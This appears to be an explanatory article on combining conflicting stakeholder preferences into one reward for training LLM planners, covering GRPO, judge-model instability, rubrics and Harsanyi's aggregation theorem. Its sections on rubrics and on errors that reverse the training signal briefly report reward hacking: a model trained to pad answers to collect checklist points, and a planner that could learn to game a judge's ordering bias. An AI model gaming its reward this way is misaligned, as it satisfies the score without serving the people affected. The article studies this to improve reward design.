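# Combining conflicting stakeholder preferences into one reward for AI planning

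## How a planner is trained when several people must share one plan

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what several people want into one decision. It arises in elections, welfare economics and, more recently, the training of AI planners. Developers commonly train a planner with a reward, a single number for how good each plan is. But a plan for a group affects several people, its stakeholders, who may disagree about how good it is. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists group travel, negotiation among several parties and dividing a committee's resources as examples. The developer has to combine the stakeholders' preferences into one number for each plan, and how they do so affects which plans the planner learns to make.

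One test case is a weekend trip from Xiamen to Fuzhou, two cities in south-east China, for at most 500 yuan per person. The first traveller is a photographer who prefers quiet places. The second has limited mobility and cannot hike. The third has little time and wants to see the popular spots. All three get the same itinerary, so at least one of them will probably have a worse trip than they would have had alone.

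### Policy, reward and GRPO

A policy is the planner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. On the Fuzhou trip, the situation is everything known so far (the conversation, the fares, the hotels that are full), and the action is the next step, such as asking a traveller a question or writing out the itinerary. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) defines reinforcement learning as learning a policy that maximizes cumulative reward, the total collected over all steps.

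When the planner is a language model, training follows a loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model receives a prompt (the travellers' request) and writes an answer (an itinerary). A second component scores the answer, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop repeats with other prompts, often for thousands of batches or more. The travellers appear in this process only through the score, so if the score leaves out the traveller who cannot hike, the optimizer cannot take her into account.

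A score of 6 out of 10 means little by itself, because on a difficult trip 6 may be the best that anyone can do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems, deals with this by comparison. The model writes several answers to the same prompt; Shao and colleagues had it write 64. Each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and the method converts that reward into an "advantage":

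advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. (The "group" in the method's name is the group of answers, not the group of travellers.) An older method, proximal policy optimization, typically trains another model of comparable size to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that model. The drawback is that only relative scores matter. Adding ten points to every itinerary changes nothing, but moving one itinerary from just above the average to just below it means that training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

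In mathematics, the reward can come from a rule. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 checked answers against known solutions and ran the code the model wrote. They added a learned model of people's preferences only later, when they extended the training from reasoning tasks to all kinds of requests. Many of those requests have no correct answer to check against. Lambert points out that asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better is a different sort of question from asking who is president of the United States.

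Zheng and colleagues write that group planning, like writing poems, lacks ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right answer against which to check an output. Developers therefore usually take the reward from a reward model trained on human judgements or from a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output. A judge model can read an itinerary for three people and return a score of "7", though its scores are not always stable.

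### Estimation and aggregation

That "7" contains the answers to two questions. How well does the plan serve each traveller? And how much should each traveller's satisfaction count? Zheng and colleagues call answering the first question estimation and answering the second aggregation. In their notation each stakeholder *i* has a satisfaction score *u*ᵢ (the technical literature says "utility") and a weight *w*ᵢ, and the reward is the weighted sum:

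reward = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

An aggregation rule turns several people's scores or rankings into one score, ranking or choice. A weighted sum is one such rule, and its result depends on each person's weight as well as how satisfied each person is. In an invented example, a plan satisfies three travellers to degrees of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. If the first traveller, who has the most demanding requirements, gets a weight of 0.67 and the others get 0.09 and 0.24, the same plan scores 0.55, even though each traveller is as satisfied as before.

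The statement that group planning lacks ground truth is too broad for estimation, as work by several of the same researchers shows. In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 650 trip-planning tasks in which the planner talks to simulated travellers in a group chat. Each traveller has a hidden table of preferences, each marked *must*, *prefer*, *avoid* or *reject*. A fixed rule compares the finished itinerary with the table, so no judge model is needed. Satisfying a strong preference adds two points to that traveller's score and violating one subtracts two; for weak preferences, the change is one point. If a traveller agrees to a compromise during the chat, the software updates the table and scores the plan against the new version, also without a judge model.

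The check works because a language model wrote the preference tables in advance, starting from the profiles of real users. Real travellers have no such table, though a developer can still question them or ask them afterwards how the trip went. The tables let developers measure what a planner misses and work on it, but they don't make the preferences easy to find. On these tasks, the best planner that Zheng and colleagues trained had recorded only about 19 per cent of the travellers' preferences by the end of the conversation.

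In 77.4 per cent of the tasks, at least two members of the group have conflicting preferences, and the average task contains 7.52 conflicts. Cheng and colleagues report two measures rather than specifying which compromise is correct. "Group utility" is the travellers' average score, minus a penalty if the planner splits the party up. "Group fairness" is the lowest traveller's score divided by the highest, times 100. A planner can raise one while lowering the other, and the hidden tables, though complete, do not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

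If the developer asked the travellers for the weights, their answers would also be preferences, about how to treat preferences, and the photographer and the sightseer may well disagree about those too. The developer would then need another rule to combine their answers.

### Noisy witnesses and real conflict

Whether enough data would settle how to combine stakeholders' opinions depends on the reason for combining them.

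When jurors vote on whether a defendant committed a crime, each makes a fallible judgment about the same fact. The French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 theorem describes how reliable their majority verdict is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem covers majority votes between two options and assumes that jurors are competent and independent, meaning that each is right more often than wrong and one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 65 per cent of the time with three jurors, about 68 per cent with five, and about 98 per cent with 101. A separate survey, also called *Jury theorems*, distinguishes the claim that larger groups are more reliable from the stronger claim that the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

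Noothigattu and colleagues carried the same idea into inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches somebody act and infers the reward that person seems to be pursuing. Their algorithm watches many teachers, whom they assume to be "like-minded", meaning that each teacher's reward is one shared, underlying reward plus random noise. They prove that, given enough teachers, two well-known algorithms perform about as well as a policy that picks one teacher at random and copies that teacher throughout. That policy comes near the best possible one, with a gap that depends on the noise. These results depend heavily on the teachers being like-minded. If their rewards were wildly divergent, Noothigattu and colleagues explain, the combined policy "may not represent coherent behavior", and there would be no ground truth to judge it against.

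Even with like-minded teachers, more data does not always identify the true reward. The same paper constructs a case with three possible actions and two candidate rewards. The two rewards have different best actions, but once the noise is added, exactly a third of the teachers choose each action under either reward. Watching infinitely many teachers forever would therefore not show which reward is the true one.

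On the Fuzhou trip it mostly fails for another reason. The photographer wants quiet and the companion wants the popular spots, and these are different preferences rather than noisy estimates of one correct weekend. A thousand more conversations would give better estimates of how much each of them minds or enjoys a crowd, but wouldn't settle whose preference should give way.

The two situations can occur together. Travellers also disagree about facts, such as whether a temple has steps or when the last train leaves, and asking several people helps settle these. Noothigattu and colleagues would treat some moral disagreement the same way. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people may share moral principles but apply them imperfectly, much as speakers of a language share its grammar but make slips. Conflicting moral judgements would then be noisy evidence about the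 shared principles. This may be right for some judgements about fairness, but it is much less plausible for a taste for crowds, and being unable to hike is not an error of judgement. A rough test is whether the disagreement would disappear if everyone had the facts and made no errors. If it would, pooling opinions helps find the right answer; otherwise, it decides whose wishes prevail.

### Two people, five options

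*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) presents a small case in which two users, labelled "You" and "Other", must agree on one of five options. Their preferences don't need to be estimated because both users have rated every option on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Option | You | Other | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | **10** | 1 |
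| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Du applies two established rules to these ratings. The first picks the option with the highest total, which is C, with 10 points against 8 for D. The second is the max-min rule, known in research on group recommendation as "least misery". It picks the option with the highest minimum rating, which is D, because its lower rating is 4 and C's is 1.

A, B and E hardly matter, since D serves each person at least as well as any of them. The choice is between C and D. Going from C to D gives You three more points and Other five fewer. Cheng and colleagues' two measures disagree in the same way when applied to these ratings, with C having the higher average (5 against 4) and D the higher fairness score (100 against 11). Du does not claim that these two rules are the only reasonable ones, but their disagreement shows that the ratings alone do not determine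 a joint choice.

Even with the same two people, ratings and training method, the choice of reward changes what the planner learns. Suppose the five options are plans that a planner wrote for one request, and GRPO trains the planner on them. If the reward is the sum of the two ratings, the average is 6.4 and the standard deviation is 2.33, so C's advantage is (10 − 6.4) ÷ 2.33, or +1.54, and the planner learns to write more plans like C. If the reward is the lower of the two ratings (the max-min rule), the average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.33, so C's advantage is (1 − 1.8) ÷ 1.33, or −0.60, and the planner learns to avoid plans like C. D has a positive advantage under both rules (+0.69 with the sum, +1.66 with max-min), but only max-min ranks it first.

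There are five main views on what a developer should do at this point. The first is to let a judge model weigh the parties afresh each time it scores a plan. The second is to fix the weights before scoring begins and add up the weighted satisfaction scores. The third is to give priority to whoever the plan serves worst, or to plans that balance the gains between people. The fourth is to treat each stakeholder's ranking of the plans as a ballot and count the ballots instead of adding satisfaction scores. The fifth is to keep several rewards separate, rather than produce a single number, and leave the trade-off to the people the plan affects.

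## Letting a judge model weigh the parties case by case

When a judge model scores the whole plan, it determines how much each person's gains and losses count. It does this separately for each group and plan, so the developer doesn't specify any weights.

The main advantage of a judge model is that it can adjust how much each party's preferences count in each case. Suppose one traveller has a severe nut allergy and another would like to see a museum. A museum visit can't make up for a dinner that could put the first traveller in hospital, and a judge model given the menu can score the plan lower for that reason alone. A developer who fixes a formula in advance has to foresee the allergy and every other need that outranks an ordinary preference.

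Some experimental support comes from training with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and science questions and compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge marks each criterion separately and software adds up the marks, with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle". One possible reason is that, under their weights, an answer that misses an essential point can make up the entire loss by meeting one important and one optional criterion. The judge still needed the rubric, since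 a model trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9 per cent on a medical benchmark, against 35.9 per cent with one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments that trained a small model on medical questions and graded it on physician-written criteria not used in training. The model scored 54.1 before training and 26.0 after training on the weighted sum of a checklist, because it learned to write answers four times as long that collected points for easy advice and buried or missed the decision that mattered. When the judge instead gave one overall score using the same checklist, word for word, the model scored 36.7. This avoided a little over a third of the loss in medicine but still left the model well below its starting score. In science, the same change recovered at most 3.2 points.

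In both experiments, the criteria are qualities of an answer for one person, either a patient or a reader, so the results don't show that a judge weighs several people's preferences well. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the nearest evidence on that question, a comparison which found that a language model mediating between stakeholders can favour marginalized groups, while a formal aggregation rule tends to raise overall satisfaction. The comparison covered only one such rule. A developer may want to favour marginalized groups, but under this approach the developer hasn't specified that preference and can't count on the judge applying it to the next plan.

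### One plan in 55 wordings

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a judge model gives a plan the same score when its wording or layout changes but its content doesn't. They took five real travel requests, adapted each for groups of two, three, five and eight, and prepared a good, a medium and a poor plan for every version, for a total of 60 plans. They produced 55 variants of each plan, using eleven kinds of change. Software made the simpler changes, such as reordering the passages about each traveller or turning prose into a table. A language model made the others, such as moving the passage about the worst-served traveller. To keep the content fixed, they first extracted each plan's facts, compromises and unmet needs into a structured record, which the rewriting model had to follow.

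Three judge models scored every version from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. They also scored each original five times, which shows how much the scores vary when the input is the same.

For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance across rewordings rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. At eight travellers it was 2.6 times the variance for unchanged text. Poor plans showed the opposite trend, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. In the most striking case, the Fuzhou trip, changing only the order in which the plan discussed the three travellers moved the score of one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, from 3.5 to 5.5. Gemini gave identical scores for identical text, so the new order caused the whole difference. Across five orders, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave scores from 3.5 to 8.3.

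The evidence that judges are unstable is stronger than the evidence that their instability grows with group size. Variance was highest at five travellers (1.28), not eight. Between two and eight travellers, Gemini's variance for medium plans grew by a factor of 6.67, while that of the third judge, Qwen3.5-Plus, shrank. When results are pooled across all three judges and broken down by kind of rewording, variance grew by a factor of 1.34, but variance for unchanged text grew by a factor of 1.33, so larger groups may make judges less steady in general. The 60 plans also come from only five requests, and the design relies on the untested assumption that a human would give all 55 versions the same score.

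No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on plans for groups, but research on judging answers for a single user has found similar instability. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated the same answers ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score. *JudgeSense* (2026) varies the judge's instructions rather than the text being judged. It points out that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a fair test has to separate this variation from the effect of wording. The travel experiment does so by including unchanged repeats.

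A closer parallel is *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), which tests whether language models can carry out an aggregation rule spelled out in the prompt. According to Du's summary, performance depended on how complex the group was and how the prompt presented the preferences. Those tasks have correct answers, so the failures were clearly mistakes. When a judge model gives a group plan an overall score, a mistake is harder to distinguish from a change in whose interests count.

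### How drift in the weights reaches the score

To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues treat the judge's overall score as if it came from a weighted sum. Here *w*ᵢ is the intended weight and *u*ᵢ the true satisfaction, from 0 to 1. The judge's implicit weight is off by ηᵢ (the drift), its estimate of satisfaction is off by δᵢ, and ε stands for any remaining noise:

score = Σ(*w*ᵢ + ηᵢ)(*u*ᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

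Multiplying out the brackets gives

score = Σ*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + Σ*w*ᵢδᵢ + Σηᵢ*u*ᵢ + Σηᵢδᵢ + ε

The first sum is the reward that the developer wanted. The second comes from misjudging how satisfied people are, the third from weight drift, and the fourth from both errors at once. If all the errors average zero, if the three sources are independent of one another, and if the judge's errors about different travellers are independent too, the variances add up:

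variance of score = Σ*w*ᵢ²Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σηᵢ*u*ᵢ) + ΣVar(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε)

The weights always sum to one, so when one traveller gains weight, the others lose the same amount. If 0.1 of weight moves from a traveller whose satisfaction is 0.9 to one whose satisfaction is 0.3, the score loses 0.09 and gains 0.03, a net loss of 0.06. If both travellers are at 0.6, the score stays the same. Drift therefore changes the score only when satisfaction is unequal, which is also when the plan contains a real compromise.

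One plan for five travellers shows how large the effect can be. In one rewording, the judge put more weight than usual on the two worst-served travellers, whose satisfaction it rated 1 and 2 out of 10, and less on the three it rated 6, 8 and 8. No weight changed by more than 0.072, but together the changes lowered the plan's score by 0.69 points.

If every traveller's weight drifts by the same typical amount, the drift term for a group of *n* becomes

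*n*² ÷ (*n* − 1) × Var(η) × variance of satisfaction across the travellers

The first factor rises from 4 for two travellers to about 9.1 for eight, but larger groups are bound to do worse only if each person's drift stays as large when more people share the weight. Zheng and colleagues describe a limiting case in which it does, and in which a noisy reward ends up little better than a coin toss. Drift can't stay that large indefinitely if the weights are never negative and sum to one, because their variance per person is then at most 1/*n*. This keeps the whole term below *n*/(*n* − 1) times the variance of satisfaction, however large the group. The algebra explains how drift does harm, but finding out how much harm it does requires measurement.

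For the measurement, Gemini had to state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. Across rewordings, drift in the weights explained only about 2 to 7 per cent of the variance in scores, but it mattered more in individual cases. With eight travellers, drift shifted a score by 14 per cent of the standard deviation on average and by 38 per cent at the 95th percentile. With two travellers, the figures were 2.6 and 10.9 per cent.

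That standard deviation measures the spread among rewordings of one plan, whereas GRPO compares different plans. Drift of this size could reverse the order of two nearly equal plans, but not of two that are far apart. The figures also cover only weights that the judge stated on request. Nobody can observe the weights inside a single overall score, and they may drift more or less than the stated ones.

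With eight travellers, most of the instability seems to come from scoring the whole group at once rather than from choosing weights. Gemini's variance was 1.57 when it gave one overall score, 0.96 when it scored each traveller separately and then chose weights, and 0.72 when equal weights replaced its own. Drift in the weights explains only part of the drop from 0.96 to 0.72, because equal weights also average out errors in the satisfaction scores better than unequal ones do. For pairs of travellers, the overall score varied the least of the three.

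### When an error reverses the training signal

Under GRPO, an error in the score does most harm when it moves an answer from one side of the group's average to the other. The gap that GRPO sees is the true gap plus the answer's own error, minus the average error of the group. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same variance, subtracting the average leaves 1 − 1/*G* of that variance, where *G* is the number of answers. Zheng and colleagues then calculate the chance that an answer one standard deviation from the average gets an advantage with the correct sign:

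P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR ÷ √(1 − 1/*G*))

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true rewards among the answers divided by the variance of the judge's errors. With an SNR of 1 and eight answers, the chance that training pushes an answer one standard deviation from the average the right way is Φ(1 ÷ √(7/8)), or about 0.86. Training would push about one such answer in seven the wrong way. An SNR of 4 raises the chance to 0.98. Using more answers doesn't help. With 64, the group size that Shao and colleagues used, the chance at an SNR of 1 is 0.84. Even with eight answers, the chance at that SNR is only 0.70 for an answer half a standard deviation from the average, and many answers lie at least that close.

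Real judges' errors are not independent, and whether this makes things worse depends on the kind of error. Zheng and colleagues say that correlated errors among answers to the same prompt reduce reliability. But if a strict judge takes a point off every answer, the advantages stay the same. If half of the error variance were shared in this way, the chance of 0.86 would rise to about 0.93. Judges can differ greatly in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the average severity of judge models marking essays differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the score range, while that of trained human raters marking the same essays differed by 0.7 to 1.0 per cent. A constant difference of that kind would not affect the advantages in GRPO.

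An error that depends on how each plan is written would still affect training. Suppose that, relative to the group's average, a judge scores a plan one standard deviation lower if it discusses the photographer first. A plan written that way that is truly one standard deviation above average would then have only an even chance of a positive advantage. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, but this one would push in the same direction each time. The planner could learn to mention the photographer later without making the weekend better for anyone. The rewording experiment shows judges whose scores would reward this, but it doesn't show a planner learning to do it.

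Work on noisy rewards is of limited help here. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, argue that comparing answers within a group already reduces the effect of noise in individual rewards. By estimating how often rewards were wrong and correcting for it, they raised accuracy on mathematics tasks by up to 6.7 percentage points. *VIMPO* (2026) reports that GRPO still did worse when a quarter of the rewards were flipped. Developers can estimate the error rate in mathematics by checking answers, but they have no comparable way to check whether a judge gave the photographer too much weight.

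### Asking again, or asking other judges

Averaging a judge's scores over *M* independent calls divides the variance by *M*, but the average still reflects the judge's own weighting, which may not match the developer's. Suppose two travellers' scores for a plan are 0.9 and 0.3, and the developer wants to count them equally, for a combined score of 0.60. A judge whose weights vary around 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.72 on average, and more calls only estimate that 0.72 more precisely. With Gemini at temperature 0, repeated calls return the same score, so the developer would have to average over rewordings of the plan instead.

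Repeated calls to the same judge are far from independent in practice. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge several times and took a majority vote. For one family of judges, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest of these judges was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five.

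Using different models helps more, but less than one would expect from the number of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of 3.51 for a panel of ten. The large gains in Condorcet's jury theorem depend on independent jurors and a question with a right answer, and a panel weighing the travellers against each other meets neither condition.

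The panels disagree partly because their judges weight attributes differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges that were badly swayed by the order of the answers). Agreement on factual accuracy was lower, at 64.2 per cent. Cao and colleagues then estimated how heavily each attribute counted in each judge's overall choices. The estimates were reproducible for any one judge, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. One model, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

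These attributes describe answers, not people, so the result may not carry over to travellers. If it does, the complaint about drift is somewhat weaker, because most of a judge's weighting would be stable from one call to the next. But a stable set of weights is an aggregation rule, and a developer who replaced the judge model would change that rule without deciding to.

### Rubrics and checklists as partial remedies

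A developer can keep the judge but restrict how it scores plans. Zheng and colleagues tried a rubric of five qualities with fixed weights, ranging from 0.30 for meeting the travellers' constraints to 0.10 for resolving conflicts, with fairness at 0.15. With this rubric, Gemini's variance on medium- and high-quality plans rose only from 0.70 with two travellers to 0.82 with eight. With an overall score, it rose from 0.45 to 1.57. A checklist of yes-or-no questions produced even higher variance, rising from 1.10 to 2.22. The checklist had three questions per traveller, so it grew with the group, and each answer that flipped from yes to no changed the score by that question's full weight.

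The rubric makes the score more consistent but doesn't set how much each traveller counts, because each quality it lists covers all the travellers together. If a plan has too many stairs for one traveller and is too crowded for another, the judge still has to decide which failure is worse when it rates "constraint satisfaction".

A steadier score didn't produce a better planner either. Zheng and colleagues trained the same planner with each of these rewards and tested it on the 650 tasks of *GroupTravelBench*:

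| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (planner before GRPO) | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |

All three rewards raised the travellers' average satisfaction and reduced fairness, and the overall score raised satisfaction the most, despite its higher variance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that noise led the planner to pursue satisfaction at the expense of equity. But pure noise should slow learning, and there is no obvious reason for it to push three planners in the same direction. Judges that consistently give more weight to average satisfaction than to the worst-served traveller would explain the pattern at least as well, and making their scores less noisy wouldn't help.

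Research on rubrics in 2026 has mostly focused on writing better criteria. According to *EvoRS* (2026), newer methods adapt the criteria to the task but generally don't change how scores are turned into a reward. Several of the improvements would help a travel planner. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks criteria with fixed software where possible and uses a judge only for the rest. On the Fuzhou trip, software can check the 500-yuan limit, which leaves the judge with questions like whether a market is too crowded. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) favours judging each criterion separately to avoid the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every mark. A request like "plan a nice weekend for the three of us" is still a problem because it is very open-ended, and *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026)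 finds that open-ended requests produce vague rubrics.

Giving criteria equal weights in the rubric does not give them equal influence, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If meeting a dietary need raises the judge's score by eight points and providing some quiet raises it by two, the dietary need has four times the influence with equal weights. Fan and colleagues tried equalizing the gaps using correct labels, but ranking mostly got worse. For one judge, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in it. Capping how much any single criterion can add to the score difference between two answers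 worked better.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gets the weights from a language model by asking it which of two criteria is more important, pair by pair, instead of requesting all the weights at once. This might reliably rank an allergy above a museum. The model would just as readily weigh the photographer's preference for quiet against the sightseer's preference for crowds, but the weight would again reflect the model's own judgment. Zheng and colleagues propose to take that decision away from the judge by fixing each traveller's weight before the judge evaluates any plan.

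## Adding up satisfaction with weights fixed in advance

With fixed weights, a judge model or ordinary software still estimates how well a plan serves each traveller, but a rule based only on the request sets how much each traveller counts. The reward is the weighted sum of the satisfaction scores. A developer using this method has to justify the weights as well as the choice to add the scores rather than multiply them or take the lowest. A famous argument from economics supports adding, but it helps much less with choosing the weights.

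### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi made the argument in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns prospects, meaning choices with uncertain outcomes. Most group plans are prospects, since a train may sell out or it may rain. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of such choices, gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and values a prospect at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

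A person's preferences fit the theory if they meet four axioms, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists. She can compare any two prospects (completeness). If she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z (transitivity). If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds (independence). If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she ranks some gamble between X and Z above Y and another below Y (continuity).

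Harsanyi's theorem has four premises:

- Each person's preferences meet these axioms.
- The group's ranking of prospects meets them too.
- Everyone, and the group, uses the same probabilities.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the group's value for any prospect is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

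Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove a two-person case by dividing fruit between Ann and Bob, and the same steps work for two travellers. Give each traveller a scale from 0 (her worst plan) to 1 (her best). Write V(*a*, *b*) for the group's value of a plan worth *a* to the first traveller and *b* to the second, and set V(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses. With the first coin, heads gives the travellers *a* and *b*, and tails gives both of them 0. With the second, heads gives *a* to the first traveller and 0 to the second, while tails gives 0 to the first and *b* to the second. Each traveller has the same even chance under either coin, so both are indifferent, and so is the group. Since the group values a gamble at its average,

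½V(*a*, *b*) = ½V(*a*, 0) + ½V(0, *b*), so V(*a*, *b*) = V(*a*, 0) + V(0, *b*)

To find V(*a*, 0), note what *a* means on the first traveller's scale: she is indifferent between that plan and a gamble with probability *a* of her best plan and otherwise her worst. The second traveller gets 0 in every case, so the group is indifferent too, and V(*a*, 0) = *a* × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the second traveller. Calling V(1, 0) *w*₁ and V(0, 1) *w*₂ gives

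V(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

The theorem applies to reinforcement learning, which aims for the highest average reward, so a developer who uses it already treats the group as an expected-utility maximizer. If the reward is not a weighted sum, the developer has to reject another of the theorem's premises. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 4 on a ten-point scale and the reward is the lower of the two scores. The first coin earns an average reward of 2 and the second earns 0, although neither traveller has any reason to care which coin the planner tosses. A defender of the max-min rule can accept this, because the second coin always leaves one traveller with nothing while the other does well. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto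 premise for gambles.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for reinforcement learning. The weights must be the same in every situation and for every policy, so a judge cannot reweigh people for each plan. The weights can be negative, because Pareto indifference covers only cases where everyone is indifferent. Pitis deliberately chooses this weak premise so that a sociopath's wishes can count against a plan. The developer can make every weight positive by adding the premise that the group prefers a plan whenever somebody does and nobody objects.

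The premise that everyone shares the same probabilities is more fragile. Suppose one traveller wants a boat trip because she expects a calm sea, and another wants it because he expects big waves. Each is 90 per cent sure, and each gains 1 point if right and loses 2 if wrong. Each therefore expects to gain 0.7 points, and both vote for the trip. But only one of them can be right, so the total will be −1 in either case. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that a group can respect people's preferences both before and after the outcome is known if everyone faces the same known probabilities, but not under uncertainty in the ordinary sense. They add that Harsanyi's theorem fails under such uncertainty for essentially the same reason. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's prospects with the planner's probabilities. That makes sense if the planner has the better weather forecast, though the planner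 may then reject a trip that both travellers asked for.

### The objection from fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the group's ranking should satisfy the independence axiom. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell his example, in which a government can give one indivisible good to either of two identical people or toss a coin to decide. If the two outcomes are equally good, independence implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. On a group trip, the good might be the only hotel room with a sea view.

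Harsanyi did not accept that lotteries make an allocation fairer. Even if they did, he argued, an official lottery would be superfluous, because accidents of birth and life history are already a "great biological lottery". He gave the example of randomly redistributing genes between people, which few would think morally better than leaving genes as they are. A related difficulty is that if fairness requires a coin toss, it seems to require another as soon as the coin has landed, and so on forever. Harsanyi (1978) made the stronger claim that the axioms of rational choice are inescapable for policy decisions.

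Epstein and Segal answer the problem of endless tossing. Once both people have had their chance, they argue, they no longer have equal claims, so the group should stick to the result. In place of independence, they assume that the group strictly prefers an even coin toss whenever it is indifferent between two options that some people rank one way and others the opposite way. Together with symmetry, continuity and a stronger Pareto condition, this leads to a quadratic formula instead of a weighted sum. For two people treated alike, one version is

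*W* = λ(*u*₁² + *u*₂²) + 2*u*₁*u*₂, with λ between 0 and 1

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two people's expected utilities before the toss. With λ at 0.5, giving the room to one person outright scores 0.5, and tossing for it scores 0.75. At λ = 1 the formula ranks prospects exactly as an equally weighted sum does, and the coin toss has no advantage.

This is a coherent alternative, but it is awkward to use as a training reward. After the toss, the loser has to count for less than the winner, or the planner would have reason to toss again, so the planner needs a record of past draws. An ordinary reward scores each finished plan separately, so with equal weights and equal satisfaction, a planner that gives the photographer the sea view on every trip gets the same reward as one that draws lots. This may not matter much for a single weekend, but it would for friends who travel together every year.

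### What the scores measure

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a quiet day in the old town and an even chance of her perfect weekend or her worst one. If the perfect weekend has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, the quiet day has a utility of 0.5. It may really be half as good for her as the perfect weekend, or it may be less good than that and get 0.5 only because she dislikes risk.

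The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to treat such numbers as a measure of well-being. Weymark set out the case in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Adding up utility can favour a different plan from adding up well-being. For example, each traveller's utility might be the square root of her well-being. If an even plan gives two travellers 0.36 units of well-being each, and an uneven one gives them 0.81 and 0.04, the uneven plan has more total well-being (0.85 against 0.72), but the even plan has more total utility (1.2 against 1.1). A developer who adds utilities would then favour the worse-off without having decided to.

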